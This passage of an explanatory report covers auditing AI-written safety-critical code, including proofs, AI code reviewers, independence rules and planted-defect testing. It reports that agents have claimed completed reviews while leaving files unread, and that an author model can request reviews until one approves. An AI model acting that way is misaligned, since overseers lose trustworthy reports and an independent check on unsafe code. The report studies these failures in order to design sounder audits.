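In a separate test, only 56% of the specifications Claude wrote passed an audit by other AI models. The most common fault, in 42.5% of them, was leaving out some behaviour the fix had to cover. The limiter's postcondition has the same fault, because it doesn't mention recovery movements.

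A proof can also cover too few ways of using the code. OSS-Verify takes its specifications from existing test programs, each of which typically makes one fixed sequence of calls to a library. Lim and colleagues illustrate the problem with an invented library that opens a stream of data, reads from it and closes it. The test program reads once, and a proof shows that it doesn't crash on any input below 64 MB. But a second read can run past the end of the data, because the library checks the size of the request against the total size of the data instead of the amount left to read.

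*Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) describes a similar bug in SymCrypt, Microsoft's cryptographic library. A routine worked in a single call but could return wrong bytes over several calls. The researchers found the bug because their proof covered repeated calls. The SymCrypt team found it independently by differential testing, which runs two implementations on the same inputs and compares the results. Both bugs, like the stale sensor reading, depend on state left by an earlier step.

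### Unverified code around a proof

In 2026, ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a version of the zlib compression library, and proved in Lean that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than 1 GB returns the original. That theorem alone would also hold for a compressor and decompressor that return their input unchanged. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes giving the code, without the proofs, to a Claude agent, which ran the program on more than 105 million generated inputs.

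The agent found no memory errors in lean-zip's verified code. But a 156-byte file could crash the part that reads zip archives, about which nobody had proved anything. The agent also found a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program uses, which the proofs didn't cover either. Saying that "lean-zip is verified" would therefore mislead someone who planned to open untrusted archives with it.

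Other gaps are harder to see. The proof of an encryption library in *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* covers the portable version of the code but not the versions that use processor instructions for handling several values at once. *Function Contracts and Beyond* (2026) describes agent-written proof files that rebuilt without errors even though one specification contradicted how the code handled a missing input.

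A proof can also depend on assumptions that the tool accepts without checking. *Fewer Assumptions by Design* (2026) found that such assumptions in Verus can hide weakened specifications while the tool still reports success. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a false proof that Lean accepted because the compiled version of a text function did not match its logical definition. The core proof checker was not at fault, and Lean's list of the proof's assumptions showed that the proof relied on the compiler. A reviewer should always ask for that list.

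### Can AI models audit specifications?

*claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 3,234 pairs, each with a plain-language requirement and a formal statement that might not match it. The pairs included 182 mismatched ones in Dafny, and the verifier accepted the code in all of them. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 saw both texts and judged whether they matched, it scored 80% to 84% across four formal languages. The score is the average of the share of matching pairs accepted and the share of mismatched pairs rejected.

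The researchers raised the scores to between 88% and 93% by splitting the task. One model translated the formal specification into English without seeing the requirement, and Claude then compared the translation with the requirement. Seeing the requirement first can bias a model's reading of the specification. If the requirement is to sort a list, for example, the model may assume that the specification requires sorting too, and not notice that a program could meet it by always returning an empty list. A stronger judge, Gemini 3.7 Flash, scored between 91% and 95% without the translation step and gained little from a version of it.

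These tests used short statements with planted errors, many of them simple negations. They don't show whether a model would notice that a specification left out an entire function, a common omission in SWE-Proof.

Model-written specifications provide a more realistic test. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) had GPT-5.3-Codex judge its own specifications for programming-contest problems. The model accepted 49 of the 191 that test cases had shown to be wrong and rejected 26 of the 336 that had passed, so about 14% of those it accepted were wrong. In *AuXSpec* (2026), experts confirmed 90 of 100 model-written specifications that automatic checks had accepted, and most of the errors were omitted boundary conditions.

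A reviewer can also check a specification mechanically by supplying a deliberately wrong program and seeing whether it verifies. This is mutation testing applied to a specification. *AxDafny* (2026) tried programs that always returned the same value or an empty result, and none met the specifications in the 234 cases where the check applied. Ma and colleagues required the code from before each bug fix to fail verification. For the robot arm, a reviewer could try the versions with the faulty timeout handler and the unprotected recovery routine. Both would satisfy the limiter's postcondition, so it is too weak.

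The property with the 100 ms delay would reject both versions, but it misses another case. If the program sends one command per movement, a person can walk up while the arm is already moving at 600 mm/s. The property still holds because the program sends no new command, but the arm is moving too fast. Translating the property back into English could reveal that it limits commands, while the original rule limits the arm's speed.

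## Whether AI review can count as approval of safety-critical code

After the tests, proofs and model reviews, someone still has to decide whether the robot arm may run beside people. Safety standards restrict who can check the arm's software and which tools they can rely on. These standards were written for human reviewers and conventional tools, so applying them to a reviewer model takes some interpretation.

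### Independence from the author

Aviation regulators accept DO-178C as the basis for approving aircraft software. According to *Safety Assurance Through Independent Verification*, a paper from LDRA, which sells verification tools, DO-178C requires someone other than the developer to carry out certain checks on the most critical software. The checker can work for the same company and report to the same manager. The aim is to keep one misreading of a requirement from affecting both the software and its verification. For example, whoever writes a piece of code shouldn't also write the tests of its detailed requirements.

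IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, can require more independence from the assessor, who judges whether the system is safe enough. According to Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments*, how much depends on the safety integrity level, a grade from 1 to 4 that rises with the risk the system must reduce. The lowest level requires only an independent person, while the upper levels require an independent department or organisation. Omron adds that a company's own staff can count as an independent organisation if their management and resources are separate from the development team's. ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, also has grades of independence, the strictest of which requires separate management, resources and authority to release the product.

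It remains unclear whether a fresh session of the model that wrote the code counts as "someone other than the developer". The rule's purpose is a better guide than its wording. A fresh session may well repeat the original misreading, and so may another company's model, since models often fail on the same cases. The standards accept human checkers even though people also share misconceptions, as Knight and Leveson's students did. But a human who checks AI-written code at least differs in kind from its author and can be held accountable for the result.

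*Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) defines independence for AI agents by three conditions. The reviewer must not share the author model's conversation, reasoning or working files. The author model's workflow must not start, configure or stop the reviewer. The reviewer must also gain nothing from the author model's success.

Many coding agents break the condition about control because they call a review tool themselves and stop when it approves. Suppose a reviewer catches a certain defect on 53% of runs, and the runs are independent. It would catch the defect five times in a row only 4% of the time, so an author model that can request five reviews and keep the best one would get an approval 96% of the time.

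### Qualifying a reviewer as a tool

In its roadmap for AI safety, the US aviation regulator, the FAA, recommends treating AI as a tool, not a human. The roadmap covers AI in aircraft and their operation, not code review. If the same view is applied to code review, a reviewer model can't be the independent person, and a team that wants to rely on it has to follow the rules for tools.

DO-178C allows a tool to replace a human check if the team first qualifies the tool under a companion document, DO-330. Pothon (2013), in *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document*, explains that its authors wanted to encourage automation as long as a tool is at least as dependable as the manual work it replaces. How much evidence the team needs depends on how critical the software is and on what an error in the tool could do:

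- A code generator can put a defect into the product, so it faces the strictest requirements. A reviewer model that edits the code would belong with it.
- A checking tool can miss a defect. A reviewer model that replaces a human reading of the code would belong here.
- A team may also use a tool's result to justify skipping some other check, for example by dropping tests because a model approved the code. For the most critical software, this requires more evidence than ordinary checking does, because the team is giving up a separate chance to find the defect.

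The team that uses the tool must write down what it needs the tool to do, then test the tool in the environment where it will run. This is manageable for a program that lists calls to `motor.set_speed`, because the requirement is that it report every call, and the team can test it on code where the calls are known.

"Find any safety defect" is harder to test as a requirement than a narrower task, such as saying whether a given speed value came from the limiter. Even on the narrower task, a language model can give different answers to the same question, so a team would have to measure how often it is wrong and repeat the measurement whenever the supplier changes the model. The stricter grade that applies when a team skips other checks also requires documentation of everything the tool does. A team can supply missing documentation itself or claim less for the tool, but it's hard to see how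 anyone could document all the functions of a general-purpose model.

DO-330 also calls for requirements that identify how the tool can fail and how it should respond, so that a failure doesn't produce a wrong result. A reviewer model should therefore return "undecided" if it times out or leaves a file unread. Many current systems would not meet this requirement. Smyth and colleagues found that agents often claimed to have completed a review when they had left files unread, and a crashed review in Anthropic's product doesn't block a merge.

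### What regulators have published

The clearest recent statement comes from a paper that EASA, the European aviation regulator, wrote for a September conference of aviation authorities (EASA, 2026). It applies the existing principle on tool qualification to AI tools. A tool may not need qualification if people or other means fully and independently verify its output. If an organisation relies on the output in a safety-related activity without such verification, it should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. So an AI reviewer that adds comments to a full human review would probably not need qualification, while one that replaces the human review would.

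Detailed rules for language models are unlikely to come soon. EASA's first regulatory proposal on AI, from November 2025, covers machine learning from data but leaves generative AI for later, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. EASA's draft concept paper (2026) adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and more advanced automation. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists trustworthy AI tools as a separate work area for 2024 to 2027.

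American policies mostly govern regulators' own staff. The FAA's *N 1370.52 Generative AI Tools and Services* (2025) bars employees from citing generative AI as direct evidence for a decision. A US Department of Transportation policy (2026) requires a qualified employee to validate AI results used in final official documents, but it excludes AI that regulated companies use or develop. Neither policy therefore covers a manufacturer's AI reviewer.

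Cars and medical devices are subject to rules on tools that apply whether or not a tool uses AI. ISO 26262, the safety standard for cars, requires a team to assess whether an error in a development tool could introduce or hide a fault, and how likely the team is to notice. ISO 13485, the quality standard for medical devices, requires manufacturers to validate the software in their quality systems, with effort in proportion to the risk. A company that counted an AI review as a quality check on a pump's dose limit would presumably have to validate the AI reviewer too.

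### Should a person still review the code?

*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) argues that human review of agents' code is becoming a formality because agents produce more code than people can read carefully, and a reviewer facing a long queue approves whatever looks right and passes its tests. An AI reviewer can examine the whole repository, run the tests and check every change at any hour. The paper also cites a 2015 Microsoft study whose title says that code reviews do not find bugs, meaning deep logic errors.

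To reduce missed defects, Monperrus proposes running several reviewers, perhaps on different models, and requiring all of them to agree before a merge. Reviewers should also be able to abstain. If three reviewers made errors independently and each caught half of all defects, at least one would object to 87.5% of defective changes. But if each also wrongly rejected 10% of good changes, together they would block about 27% of those. Correlated errors would shrink the benefit, as they did when Monperrus and coauthors repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment.

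Monperrus proposes reviewers that specialise in security to address blind spots that an author and a reviewer share. This is a good answer for well-known types of vulnerability, because a specialist can learn them from many other programs. It is less convincing for rules specific to one machine, because a reviewer can know a great deal about security without knowing that a jam recovery can start while someone is standing beside the arm.

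The paper's position on safety is less radical than its title suggests. Monperrus would keep human approval for high-risk changes and for regulated code where a named person must be legally accountable. The argument for removing human review is about routine changes, where a missed defect usually does less harm.

Pereira and colleagues take a more cautious view based on CR-Bench-v2, arguing that AI reviewers should assist with reviews but not decide what merges. The best reviewers missed about two thirds of the known bugs, so their approval meant little, though most of their comments were useful. The weakness of this position is that it relies on human reviewers, and the benchmark didn't measure what share of the bugs they catch.

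Kamalı and colleagues propose that people supervise the agents and make the decisions at fixed points in the review. This keeps responsibility clear and doesn't depend on a model detecting that it needs help. They have not tested this proposal, and they cite a worrying study in which AI assistance led human reviewers to report more minor issues but no more serious defects. EASA also warns that just putting a human in the loop is not enough.

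Measurements of how many bugs human reviewers find vary widely. Kamalı and colleagues report that Fagan's formal inspections in the 1970s found up to 80% of errors before testing. But those inspections used trained moderators, individual preparation, checklists and a check of every correction, so they are a poor guide to how much a busy developer finds in a pull request. At the other extreme, human reviewers caught none of the kernel bugs in the Sashiko test, because the test included only bugs they had missed.

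Neither figure gives a human catch rate to compare with a model's. To find out whether a reviewer model is as dependable as the people it would replace, a company would have to give both the same changes to review, with the time and information they would have in practice.

Even Monperrus keeps a person involved for safety-critical code, so the main disagreement is over what that person should do. Asking an engineer to reread thousands of plausible lines probably adds little. More model reviews can't replace an engineer who checks whether the safety claims are the right ones and whether the evidence supports them.

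### A complete audit

An audit built on this division of work starts before the code exists. Sion and April propose a "verification contract", a list of what the team must demonstrate and what evidence it needs. A person approves the list in advance so that the author model can't fit the claims to the code it wrote. An AI model can draft the list, but the engineers should compare it with the hazard analysis and then add any further claims from the pull request's description, such as "Fully tested".

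Each claim needs evidence that could prove it wrong. For the robot arm, the list might begin like this.

| Claim | Evidence that would decide it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Every call to `motor.set_speed` uses the limiter's output | A trace of where each speed value comes from | Refuted by the recovery routine |
| The arm stays slow when the scanner has no recent reading | Generated sequences that include scanner failures | Refuted by the timeout handler |
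| The tests would fail if the limiter were disconnected | A mutant that sends speeds straight to the motor | Refuted, because the tests still pass |
| No other route can move the arm | A trace of message queues, manual controls and functions chosen at run time | Undecided |
| The arm slows down in time if someone arrives during a movement | Speed measurements on the real arm | Undecided |

The team should write down its assumptions too. An FAA report on assurance cases, which are documented arguments that a system is safe, defines an assumption as something the argument relies on without defending it. The safety argument for the robot arm assumes that a working scanner detects everyone who comes near, which no review of the code can check.

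Mechanical checks come next because they take few resources and don't depend on the author model's assumptions. The reviewing side has to run them itself, on the exact version it may release. A program rather than a model should act on a decisive result. In the table, these checks refute three claims before any reviewer model reads the patch.

When a check can't run, the claim it was meant to test must stay undecided. Sion and April learned this from a mistake in their own experiment. Their software couldn't run tests that used a common feature for repeating a test with different values, and counted those tests as failures. They made up 282 of the 323 tests first classed as invalid. An author model exposed the mistake by refusing to change correct code in response to the false failures.

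The remaining claims go to reviewers that did not write the code. Each reviewer gets one specific question, such as whether the manual control panel can move the arm without using the limiter. The reviewers work in fresh sessions, without the author's summary, and record their answers before seeing anyone else's. One reviewer should assume the safeguard fails and look for the sequence of events that causes the failure.

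A reviewer should also write some tests before it sees the code. Sion and April tested this on three small web services, for which Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote the code and its own tests. They checked which of 46 planted faults each set of tests caught over five runs.

| Who wrote the tests | Planted faults caught |
|---|---|
| The author model | 85.1% |
| The same model in a fresh session, from the specification only | 90.6% |
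| The same model in a fresh session, with the code | 93.7% |
| The same model in a fresh session, from the specification first and then with the code | 95.4% |
| GPT-5.5, from the specification first and then with the code | 85.1% |

The author model sometimes got a behaviour right in its code but didn't test for it. For example, a payment service used a key to recognise repeated requests, so that it charged the customer only once. The author correctly linked each key to the user, but its tests missed a planted fault that linked the key to the login session instead, which could allow a second charge after a new login. On this fault and a similar one, the author's tests missed the fault in all 10 cases, while the fresh session that used both the specification and the code caught it in 6.

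Using a model from a different company didn't help in this experiment, though the comparison can't separate the effect of the company from that of the model's ability. More runs didn't always help either. On one service, all four sets of tests from Claude caught the same 14 of 15 faults in every run.

Starting from the specification also exposed ambiguities. The researchers deliberately left five questions open in the payment service's specification. Claude raised some of them when it worked from the specification first, but never when it started with the code. An unanswered question about what a safeguard should do is a good reason to leave a claim undecided.

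When a reviewer finds a fault, it reports the sequence of events that causes the fault and the claim that the fault breaks. It withholds the test, because the author model could then write code that only passes that test. It also doesn't repair the fault, since that would make it a second author. After each repair, the team reruns all the evidence, because a correction to the recovery routine could break ordinary movements. The team needs to limit the number of rounds, and any claim still broken after the last one is reported to a person as broken.

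The audit should treat a reproducible failure as refuting a claim. It should leave the claim undecided if a model objects but nobody can reproduce the problem, or if a model approves without evidence that someone can check. Several approvals of this kind still leave the claim undecided, because the reviewers may all have made the same mistake.

A person then decides whether to release the code, using a single list of the claims, evidence, undecided items and assumptions. They may need to order a test on the real arm, narrow a claim, or have the author model simplify the code. They also settle disputes about the tests. Every finished program in Sion and April's experiment was correct, but an automatic gate using the most thorough set of tests would still have rejected 8 of 15, even with the faulty software corrected. A person who could see the disputed test might have settled the matter in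 minutes. Sion and April have not tested whether such a report improves people's decisions.

### Planting defects to measure the audit

A team can measure how well its audit works by planting known defects and counting how many the audit finds. In Sion and April's experiment, each planted fault changed one place in a correct program. The researchers wrote 14 of the 46 faults, and two AI models that weren't being tested wrote the rest. An automatic check confirmed that each faulty program passed the ordinary tests and failed a hidden set, which shows that the fault was real and not obvious.

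Each of the three failures needs its own planted examples:

- For a missing integration, leave the limiter intact and let one route go around it. In some examples, that route should be in a file that the patch doesn't touch.
- For a violated invariant, change what happens in an unusual state, such as after a scanner timeout or during a restart.
- For an overclaim, leave the code alone and strengthen the description, for instance from "ordinary movements are limited" to "all movements are limited".

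A defective change planted to test an AI reviewer shouldn't contain clues to the defect, such as an import left unused after a call was removed. Each defective change also needs a correct version that is otherwise identical. If the reviewer rejects both, it probably hasn't found the defect. The reviewer should get credit only if its report identifies the actual fault.

The team should report results for each of the three kinds of failure separately. Suppose it plants 30 of each, and the audit finds every broken invariant and every overclaim but only 15 of the missing integrations. The overall detection rate is 83%, even though the audit misses half of the disconnected safeguards.

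Small samples are also weaker evidence than they seem. By the $3/n$ rule, an audit that finds all 30 planted defects of one type could still miss up to about 10% of similar defects. Lowering that limit to 1% requires finding about 300 planted defects without a miss. Thirty near-copies of one defect provide much weaker evidence than 30 different defects.

Planted defects can also give a rough estimate of how many real ones remain. Suppose the team plants $S$ defects, and the audit finds $s$ of them along with $r$ real ones. If real defects are as easy to find as planted ones, the total number of real defects is about

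$$R = \frac{rS}{s}$$

If the audit finds 32 of 40 planted defects (80%) and 8 real ones, the estimated total is 10 real defects, so 2 remain. But if the audit is only half as likely to find a real defect as a planted one, the estimated total is 20 and 12 remain.

Real defects are probably harder to find than deliberately planted ones, because they have already survived the author model's own checks. If an AI model plants the defects, it can only plant ones it can think of, and a similar reviewer may think of them too. Sion and April couldn't compare real and planted defects because their author model never produced a faulty program.

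Planted defects can't test whether the claims are the right ones either. If the engineers limit the speed in each command but forget that the arm may already be moving fast, the audit could find every planted violation of the wrong rule. Reintroducing defects from past incidents helps, because those include mistakes nobody had thought to plant. The team should repeat the measurement when it changes the reviewer model, the instructions or the tools.

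### Results from live use

Live use can reveal defects that nobody planted, but the published figures discussed here do not show how many defects got past an AI reviewer in safety-critical code. Meta's low incident rate comes from changes that its system had selected as low-risk, and Anthropic publishes an average price per review. Sion and April report that independent testing used between 67,000 and 126,000 tokens (the units of text that models process) for each small service, in addition to the tokens used to write the code.

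A company could publish that number if it traced each later defect to the change that introduced it, as kernel developers do with their "Fixes:" tags, and recorded what the audit had concluded about that change. Counting only the defects revealed by incidents would give too low a number, because a defect such as a disconnected dose limit can go unnoticed for years, until someone enters a dangerous dose. The company would also have to test its safeguards regularly in the finished product, for example by requesting an excessive dose from a pump that isn't connected to a patient.
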